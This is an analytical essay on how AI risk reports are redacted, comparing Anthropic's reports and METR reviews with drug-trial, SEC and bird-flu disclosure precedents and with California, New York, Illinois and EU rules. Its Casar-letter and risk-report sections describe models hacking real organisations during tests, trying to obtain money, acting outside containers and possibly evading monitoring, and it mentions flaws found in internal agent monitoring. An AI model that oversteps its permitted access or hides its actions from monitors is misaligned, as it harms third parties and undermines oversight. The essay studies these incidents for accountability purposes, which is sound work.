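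In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic promises reviewers more freedom. They must not disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but Anthropic says it won't restrict what else they publish, including concerns about its conduct during the review. A veto over the whole review would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

METR also had limited ability to check what Anthropic told it. In 2025 it asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to METR's checklist, so that it could compare their accounts. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview can reveal a careless answer, but it is a weak test of whether a company is deliberately hiding something. METR published its checklist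 questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

METR also has no power to restore a redacted passage or demand a document. The European Ombudsman couldn't restore the redacted Humira passages either, but her office had a legal right to inspect the EMA's files, while METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it.

### The incident that Anthropic redacted in full

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The report raised two earlier ratings from "very low" to "low".

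The first concerned misalignment, the risk that a model's own behaviour leads to catastrophe. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk because of recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

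The second was a correction to the February report's rating for chemical and biological weapons, after Anthropic discovered that its blocking classifiers had not been running on its contractor platforms for 11 months. It had a model scan every message that people had sent on those platforms in that time, about 133 million exchanges. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which people tried to provoke bad answers. Staff read those 62, plus 30 transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

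Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the danger. But because it had overlooked a gap of this size for 11 months, it wrote that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This higher likelihood is a good reason to raise the rating, and it applies to the rest of the report too.

The most unusual part of the August report was a review by one of Anthropic's own models. The company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything that the company knew. The model finished in 24 minutes. Its review began by noting the conflict of interest in a Claude model assessing a report on Claude models, and it described the section as candid and largely faithful. It also made three criticisms, which The Next Web summarises:

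- One part of the report was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment. The company could have published a more abstract account, and "the public record is poorer for its absence".

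Anthropic published the review and accepted the criticisms as fair, though the incident stayed redacted. It said the first two criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail had there been more time.

A review like this is poor evidence of safety, because a model with hidden flaws might overlook or excuse the same flaws in related models. The review's criticisms deserve more weight, since Anthropic had little to gain from publishing them. The model could also search internal messages and code, so it could find omissions from the full version as well as the public one. But outsiders can't tell whether the model was right about the incident, because they have only its description of how informative the missing text is.

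The suggestion of a more abstract account resembles the EMA's preference for anonymising patient narratives over deleting them. Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to try a summary before redacting an incident in full. A summary might be impossible if, for example, any description of the incident would reveal a weakness Anthropic has not yet fixed. If that was the reason here, Anthropic could publish an account later.

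thezvi had been sceptical of the risk reports and changed position after reading this one, because Anthropic had disclosed embarrassing failures that nobody had forced it to reveal. The failures themselves were no worse than the blogger had expected. But thezvi worried that the redacted incident might be worse. The blogger was less impressed by the arguments for low risk, found them weaker than expected, and leaned towards rating the misalignment risk as medium.

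The Next Web and thezvi noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review, and thezvi thought it should request one next time.

The cybersecurity incidents behind the first change had also prompted questions in Congress. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three incidents, and Rep. Casar's office (2026) wrote to ask whether it could now confirm that these were the only ones. Anthropic (2026) explains that its first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering evidence that METR had requested, before METR had read any of it. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents.

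### Whether each gap needs a mark

METR tried a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wrote the public report itself, so the companies did not choose its arguments or conclusions.

The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and examine non-public evidence (METR, 2026). METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control over the public report. These terms are better for readers than the veto in METR's other 2026 reviews, because a company could keep a fact secret but could not suppress METR's opinion.

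Instead of marking every redaction, METR states in its report that, except where noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". METR could therefore leave out less important information without showing where. Anthropic's footnotes, by contrast, show where text is missing but not whether it matters.

METR's statement is probably more useful to most readers than the footnotes. A reader can't tell from five footnotes about intellectual property whether to worry, but METR's statement shows that an outsider has considered the question and risked its reputation on the answer. However, the statement concerns only METR's conclusions, and a reader with a different question might need information that METR considered unimportant. It also can't cover evidence that a company never showed METR. A report could easily mark each gap and also include the reviewer's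 judgment of how much the missing text matters.

Anthropic's policy requires the reviewer to say whether any redaction is material to the reviewer's *disagreements* with the report. A reviewer who agrees with everything could therefore truthfully report no material redactions, even if the redacted text was what persuaded them. METR avoided this problem in 2025 by also naming the redactions that mattered to its assessment of Anthropic's claims. The statement in the *Frontier Risk Report* covers anything important to METR's conclusions, whether or not they agree with a company's. Readers of the public version need to know about both kinds of redaction, especially those that hide evidence that led the reviewer to agree, because without that evidence they may have no good reason to agree themselves.

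## AI disclosure laws: who may demand the unredacted report

METR can read only what Anthropic agrees to show it, and Anthropic can rewrite its own policy. A law could give outsiders a firmer right to the full version. As of December 2026, two sets of rules on disclosing catastrophic AI risks apply: California's SB 53, in force since January, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois's required audits don't start until 2028. The three state laws share a template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so most of what follows about California also applies to the other two.

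### What SB 53 lets developers remove

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report with each new one. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and add summaries of their risk assessments to each transparency report. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

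Readers can't easily tell which models the law covers, because developers often keep the amount of training computation secret. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model meets them.

A developer may redact these documents where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the removed text for five years.

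SB 53's test for whether a redaction is "necessary" considers only the harm that disclosure would do. A developer can therefore redact a real trade secret even if the whole case for the model's safety depends on it. By contrast, the SEC doesn't let companies redact material terms from a contract, and the EMA normally refuses to redact a trial's methods or side effects.

SB 53's commercial ground for redaction, trade secrets, is narrower than Anthropic's, which covers any intellectual property. To be redacted under SB 53, the commercially sensitive passage that METR thought Anthropic had mislabelled would have to be a trade secret or fit one of the law's other grounds.

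SB 53's duty to describe each redaction could also produce more informative redactions than those in Anthropic's February report. The line that replaced section 4.5.2.8 gives a reason for the redaction but almost no description of what was removed. A list item that reads only "Redacted" gives no reason or description, which Anthropic could defend only if any description would itself be dangerous. But the duty applies only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with SB 53, and the law requires summaries of risk assessments rather than full risk reports. A developer can leave an awkward finding out of a summary without redacting anything, so it would not have to mark or explain the omission.

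### Who can see the full version in California

SB 53 gives nobody outside the company an express right to the unredacted text. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, by suing a developer for up to $1 million per violation. Publishing a document that doesn't comply with the law is a violation, so an unjustified redaction could lead to a lawsuit, and the Attorney General might then obtain the full text as evidence. The developer must keep that text for five years, so it should still exist. But the Attorney General would first need a reason to suspect a violation, and the public version may not provide one.

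An employee could alert the Attorney General to a false reason for a redaction. The law protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the disclosure rules. Someone who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions is well placed to notice a false reason.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban resembles the rule against half-truths that investors used against Arena, but it doesn't let readers of an AI report sue.

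Public records requests won't help much either. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries, and reports of critical safety incidents, are exempt from the state's Public Records Act. Charles Seife lost his case against the FDA, but he at least received thousands of pages, and a judge considered his objections to the redactions.

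An earlier, stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have given the Attorney General access to each developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to LegiPlex, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Lawmakers also weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential, when the bill had originally required developers to publish them.

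After the veto, the governor's expert group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach and named whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation as ways to verify. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but it requires large developers only to describe their approach to using third-party evaluators and how far those evaluators were involved.

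### New York's rulemaking power

New York's history is similar. The original RAISE Act would have required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and given the state's Attorney General the right to read the full one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended version in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) drops that right and repeats California's redaction clause almost word for word. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for each violation after the first.

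New York may still end up with more access than California, because it is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. The law allows the office to consider new reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks, but doesn't specify whether these would be the redacted or full versions. If the office asked for full versions, a developer might challenge the rule by pointing out that legislators had removed a similar right from the bill.

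### The Illinois auditor

Illinois comes closest to giving an outsider the full text. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, which no state had required before, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published under the law. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result.

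The audit covers compliance with the part of the law that contains the redaction rule, so an auditor should be able to judge whether each redaction was necessary and whether the published reason was accurate. California and New York do not require any official or outsider to make that judgment.

The report then goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions". The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive only a redacted copy. If the auditor objects to a redaction and has to discuss the hidden text to explain why, the developer may be able to redact that explanation too. The law doesn't entitle officials to demand an unredacted report, although its drafters apparently expected them to hold one sometimes, because it exempts any in the state's possession from freedom of information requests.

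The developer can also require the auditor to read the report on site, ban note-taking and impose confidentiality. These precautions are sensible for information about weapons or security, but they make a long argument harder to check. The auditor has to report on whether the developer complied with its framework, which doesn't establish that the model is safe, because a developer could faithfully follow a poor framework.

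*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving evaluators much wider access, similar to that of employees doing comparable work. The developer would have a narrow right to redact the evaluators' public report, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. Illinois doesn't require its auditors to make such a statement.

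In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing, according to CIO Dive. One covers how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors.

### What the EU's AI Office receives

In the EU, companies give the full text to a regulator. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, as published in July 2025, a signatory sends its unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. It also sends a report on each model that might pose systemic risks, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory may redact that report only if national security law requires it, and must keep supporting documentation for at least ten years. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code also calls for independent external evaluators to test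 models.

The public gets only summaries of signatories' frameworks and model reports, published only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code doesn't require them to mark or explain what they removed. An outsider could request the full documents from the Commission, as Gøtzsche and Jørgensen did from the EMA, but would have to overcome the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

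A developer that has signed the Code must show EU officials passages of its framework that California officials have no express right to see. But readers in California are more likely than readers in the EU to learn that a passage is missing.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Applies to signatories |
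| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | Same as California | In public summaries: effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information |
| Notice to the reader | Character and justification of the redaction | Same as California | Same as California | None required |
| Holder of the full version | Developer, for five years | Developer, for five years | Developer, for five years; auditor has access | Developer and AI Office |
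| Prior approval of redactions | None | None | None | None |
| Right of challenge | Attorney General can sue | Attorney General can sue | Attorney General can sue | No right for readers; the Commission can demand information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

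A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that California counts as large. The European fines could be far more serious, and the Commission has been able to impose them on developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. However, they apply to breaches of the AI Act, not of the Code itself.

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The FRONTIER Act, one of several federal proposals, would require developers to report critical safety incidents, according to CFO Dive.

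### Representative Casar's letters to Anthropic

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran it, although the models had been told they had no access. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 21 colleagues wrote to Anthropic, asking it to release the logs and answer 17 questions within two weeks (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Twenty-nine lawmakers signed a similar letter to OpenAI, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026).

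Some of the lawmakers' questions were about the incidents, such as when Anthropic learned of each one, what instructions the models had, and how one model had tried to obtain real money. Their most far-reaching question went beyond these incidents to how many times in the past year a model in use inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone.

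The lawmakers also questioned Anthropic's explanation that the incidents were operational failures, rather than failures of the models' values, because the models believed the internet was simulated. The published evidence for that belief seemed to be the models' written reasoning. The lawmakers cited Anthropic's own research, which found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour, and asked whether the company had tested for the belief in any other way.

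Anthropic replied on 24 August. By Casar's account, it acknowledged that the first of the three incidents went undetected for about three months, and that it began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It wrote that Mythos 5 had recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, but then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". It also said that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour, and it described follow-up experiments but gave few results.

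On 2 September Casar called the reply "insufficient". Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions, and had not addressed the one about models acting outside their containers. It also had not fully explained the models' instructions and reasoning, the attempts to get money, or its rules for reporting incidents to the government. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September and asked Anthropic to publish a report as detailed as the one OpenAI had released in August. OpenAI had also withheld its logs, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

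Casar's best point was that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its claim about the safeguards without the logs. A reader who follows IQWiG's rule would give that claim no credit for now. But the lawmakers had asked Anthropic to publish the logs, and logs of a successful attack might reveal weaknesses in the victims' systems. Refusing a private inspection could have been harder for Anthropic to justify.

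Anthropic could refuse either request, because a letter from members of Congress has no legal force. Casar cited no power to compel an answer and threatened no penalty. A House committee can issue a subpoena, but an individual member can't. Casar sits on the oversight committee, but his party was in the minority and didn't control it. On the day of the first letter, members also urged Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The correspondence still produced some information, probably because ignoring 22 members of Congress would have looked bad. However, the fourth incident came to light when Anthropic's staff were gathering evidence for METR.

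SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report the hacks to California. Most of its categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, partly because legislators narrowed the definition late in the process. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Casar and his colleagues had asked whether the models evaded monitoring and whether their reasoning showed any attempt to conceal what they were doing. The answers would help establish whether Anthropic had to report the incidents, and the evidence is in the logs that the company withheld.

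## Which lessons carry over to AI and where the comparison fails

Representative Casar could not make Anthropic hand over its logs, but an EMA official who doubts a redaction in a trial report can read the full text. The table below gives the answers to the four questions from the first section for each main case. The last two rows concern hazardous information: two bird flu papers from 2011 and 2012, and the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

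| Case | Who holds the full version | Test for withholding text | Who can challenge it | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamiflu trial reports | Roche; the EMA for some trials | None fixed; Roche's reasons kept changing | Researchers, through requests and publicity | About 17 hours' relief; fewer hospital admissions unproven |
| Reboxetine trials | Pfizer | None stated | IQWiG, by calling the benefit unproven | No proven benefit, and proof of harm |
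| Trial reports published by the EMA | The company and the EMA | Particular words must cause a particular harm | The EMA before publication; requesters and the Ombudsman later | Few justified secrets; no hidden danger identified in the Humira text |
| Eteplirsen trial data | Sarepta and the FDA | Customary secrecy and foreseeable commercial harm | The requester, in court | Nothing; the disputed text stayed hidden |
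| FDA rejection letters | The company and the FDA | For press releases, the ban on half-truths | Investors and the SEC | Companies had repeated 14% of the FDA's statements |
| Contracts filed with the SEC | The company; SEC staff on request | Immaterial and customarily private | SEC staff | Trading patterns suggest that some hidden terms mattered |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic; METR for some sections | Anthropic's own list of grounds | Reviewers can object but can't restore text | Mostly minor redactions; errors in the unredacted text |
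| California's SB 53 | The developer | "Necessary" to protect secrets, security or safety | The Attorney General | Nothing yet |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer and the AI Office | Public summaries may omit sensitive material | The Commission | Nothing yet |
| H5N1 bird flu papers | The scientists, the journals and a US advisory board | Direct misuse with a significant, near-term risk | The board, by giving advice | The board reversed its advice, with six dissents on one paper |
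| Cryptographic weaknesses | The two companies and the US government | None published | No formal route | Nothing; the methods remain secret |

In these cases, missing documents did more damage than blacked-out words. Judgments about Tamiflu and reboxetine changed when researchers obtained entire unpublished trials, and drug companies left deaths out of their press releases without marking the omission. People who read the text behind the marked redactions in the Humira reports, or in Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, found nothing that overturned the conclusions. This pattern is only suggestive, because the eteplirsen data and Anthropic's section 4.5.2.8 were never made public.

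The comparison also stops being reassuring when the redactions are large. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. That is closer to the unpublished Tamiflu trials than to a filed contract with one price redacted. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

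Giving a regulator the full version was not enough to limit redactions. The EMA and the FDA both had complete trial reports, yet the EMA rejected three-quarters of the commercial redactions that companies proposed in its first year of publishing them, while the FDA accepted most of Sarepta's. The EMA applied a stricter test and had a list of facts that companies normally can't redact. The EU's AI Office can also read a developer's whole framework, but nobody has to approve what the developer leaves out of the public summary.

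### Who decides what is important

Under US securities law, the test for an omission is whether the missing fact would have mattered to a reasonable investor. Similarly, Anthropic counts a report as "significantly redacted" only if the missing facts would have mattered to a reasonable safety researcher, but it also requires that the cuts leave readers unable to judge the report's conclusions.

The tests for materiality and for significant redaction look alike but have different consequences. A company has to publish a contract term that is material, whereas if Anthropic's report is significantly redacted, the redacted text stays hidden from the public and at most an outside reviewer gets to read it.

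For both SEC filings and Anthropic's risk reports, the company applies the test first. SEC staff can then demand the full contract and disagree with the company, and in a fraud case a court can decide whether an omitted fact was material. But only Anthropic's own executives, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a risk report is significantly redacted.

Whether outside review is compulsory also depends on how capable the models are, and the August 2026 report was a close case on this condition. A doubling of the pace of AI progress would have met it. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The consultant Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated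 from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, most readers would have taken "not yet" to mean that the threshold was some way off. An investor who relied on such a sentence could have argued in court that it was a half-truth, as Arena's shareholders did over the rat study. Readers of a risk report had no such option, and they learned of the private estimate because Anthropic had voluntarily shown METR the unpublished version.

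### When disclosure would harm the public

The EMA can reject a drug company's claim of commercial harm because patients need the information. When information is hazardous, the public has an interest in both disclosure and secrecy, because people want to know how large a risk is but don't want potential attackers to learn how to cause harm. O'Reilly's principle that public health should trump commercial interests therefore can't settle a dispute over a hazard. A reviewer can still test whether the claimed hazard is real, as a US advisory board did with the bird flu papers.

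In 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. Each team had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but about 59% of the people known to have caught it had died. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, how much of the work the journals should publish.

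In December the board unanimously recommended that the scientists and journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members called this advice unprecedented in the life sciences, in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The advice was not binding, but the US health department agreed with it and passed it on to them.

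Three months later the board read revised papers, questioned the scientists and received a classified briefing. It then unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further corrections, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012).

The majority thought the revised papers would not soon help anyone misuse the research, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne. They expected health officials to use the findings to watch for threatening strains in nature. They also worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be withholding useful health information.

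The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They thought the altered viruses appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, and that existing surveillance could make little use of the mutations in the near term. The health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) accepted the majority's advice in April. CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported that the Dutch government was still using export-control laws to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper.

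The reversal doesn't prove that the first recommendation was wrong, since the papers had changed and the board had new information. Outsiders couldn't fully check the second recommendation either because, according to NIH, the board had relied partly on unpublished epidemiological data and security information. But they knew how the members had voted, what test the board had applied, and why six members disagreed. By contrast, readers of Anthropic's February report learned only that section 4.5.2.8 was missing because of "public safety considerations".

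The board's test is also useful for AI reports. The board supported open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. A working method for bypassing a model's safeguards would probably qualify for withholding under this test. The number of times a safeguard failed in testing usually would not, because an attacker can't do much with the number alone.

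The board had no way to show the details only to people who needed them. The government had said in December that it was working on one, but in March the board was still asking for it and noted that many of the obstacles were legal. The details therefore had to go to every reader or to none, much as the EMA had insisted in 2008 about its trial reports. AI developers already share confidential material with external reviewers, so they have less excuse for treating full publication and full secrecy as the only choices.

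### When a hazard stops being secret

Hazardous information can stay dangerous for a long time, so a fixed limit like the SEC's usual ten years doesn't suit it. But some hazards end, probably including the one in the cryptography case.

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency, urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports both announcements.

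Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the new US post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They didn't name any algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries.

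The three omissions are separate, and the argument for secrecy is strongest for the methods. Publishing them could help attackers everywhere at once, and nobody can replace the internet's encryption quickly. The two companies plan to move their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, and Britain's timetable gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. Once most systems have switched, the methods will be far less useful to attackers, although already intercepted messages could stay at risk. The companies could therefore tie publication to progress on the switch, much as the EMA lets a drug company hide interim results only until the trial ends. They did not set a date or condition for publication in their statement.

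Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to judge. A name would tell attackers where to look, but experts were already guessing. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected several of their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged in its guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", though he cautioned that cryptographers use that word in their own way. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements.

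The stock analysts who asked the SEC for its records drew similar inferences when it refused. If Valsorda is right, the NSA's guidance had already given skilled attackers a good clue, while most other people learned little from it. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) described increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

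The secrecy is easier to accept because the official advice is to switch to post-quantum cryptography regardless of which algorithm is weak. But an organisation that can't replace everything at once would want to know what to replace first, and Soghoian warns that a rushed switch could be expensive and take important systems offline.

The public-safety case for hiding the exact timelines is even weaker. Knowing the dates wouldn't help anyone break a cipher, though it might give rivals or foreign governments a hint about how advanced the unreleased models are. It would also let outsiders check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". The EMA would expect a separate justification for each of the three omissions, but the companies gave one general explanation for all of them.

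### What official confirmation adds

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery on 3 December, before the companies' statement. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He also said it was separate from a theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography that Anthropic had published that week, which many people had confused with the discovery.

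The confirmation made it much less likely that the warning was a mistake or a publicity stunt. The NCSC has relevant expertise, doesn't sell AI models, and would have embarrassed itself if the discovery turned out to be worthless. An ordinary reader could reasonably conclude that the weaknesses exist and that it makes sense to switch to the new standards.

But Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and it is unclear from his remarks whether British mathematicians had checked the work themselves. The British and American assurances that there is no immediate threat may therefore rely on the same evidence.

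Whitehouse also left the NSA to explain why the details were secret. He confirmed the finding without endorsing the secrecy, whereas METR has often done roughly the reverse. It judged Anthropic's redactions reasonable but warned that it couldn't directly verify some of the hidden estimates. Outsiders need an opinion both on whether the hidden material supports the findings and on whether there is good reason to hide it.

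The NSA also has a conflict of interest in judging secrecy about codes, because it both breaks and protects them. Soghoian asks whether it already knew of the weaknesses, which nobody without access to classified information can answer. He also cites a Reuters report that the agency had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules that would give it a "first look" at future findings. Such rules would make outsiders depend even more on an agency that may benefit from keeping those findings secret.

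### Reports without a protocol

When the EMA forbids a company to redact a trial's protocol, it is clear which document the rule covers. AI risk reports have no component as clearly defined. Anthropic admits in its policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. It also expects developers to disagree about what a good risk assessment looks like.

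The thresholds also change. Anthropic's August report has sections on updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and it deserves credit for listing the changes. A drug company that changed its main outcome mid-trial would also have to disclose this, but readers could compare the new outcome with the original protocol and ask whether the results had influenced the change. Readers of an AI report often don't know what the developer, before running the test, would have counted as a bad result.

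A regulator therefore couldn't copy the EMA's list of protected facts word for word. Even without an agreed layout, it could require developers to disclose the same kinds of facts: what a test measured, how many people or attempts it involved, what result would have raised concern, and whether the developer changed that standard after seeing the data. METR could criticise Anthropic's survey of 16 employees so effectively because it knew the number of participants and the exact answer options.

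### Models that change within months

Researchers who requested trial data from the EMA typically waited 43 weeks to receive all of it, long enough for Anthropic to publish at least one new risk report. Seife's lawsuit lasted more than five years. If outsiders' challenges to AI redactions took that long, few people would usually still be using the model by the time a challenge was resolved.

Even in voluntary reviews, reviewers struggle to keep up with AI development. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July. METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days after that date and its review of the automated research section 113 days after. Checking redactions before publication, as the EMA does, therefore suits AI better than handling most disputes after someone asks, as the FDA does, but the EMA's 120-day timetable would have to be shorter.

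Reports on a model still have value after it is retired. The August report claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in newer ones, and anyone who wants to check that claim needs good information about the earlier models. Researchers were likewise still using Roche's trial reports nine years after their release.

Fast replacement also weakens some reasons for secrecy. A training method, for example, loses value once rivals have overtaken it. A developer could review its old redactions each time it publishes a new report and restore whatever is now harmless to publish. Until the rules changed in 2019, companies had to do something similar at the SEC when their confidential treatment orders expired.

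### Testing a model instead of reading about it

Anyone with an account can test a released AI model, an advantage outsiders never had with Tamiflu because they could not repeat Roche's trials to find out what the company was hiding. METR, for example, found Anthropic's published argument inadequate but agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly on the basis of its own tests.

These tests can replace some of the missing evidence about what a model can do, but they reveal little about how its developer monitors or restricts it inside the company. Charnock and colleagues note that most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface, which gives them little insight into these practices. In March 2026, a METR employee instead spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that the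 company hadn't known about.

Outsiders also can't test a model that the developer never releases. The August report covered "Model 2", a stronger model that Anthropic had no plan to release. thezvi could only speculate about whether it was specialised for internal work or too dangerous to sell. The public has little information about such a model beyond the developer's report and the opinions of any reviewers.

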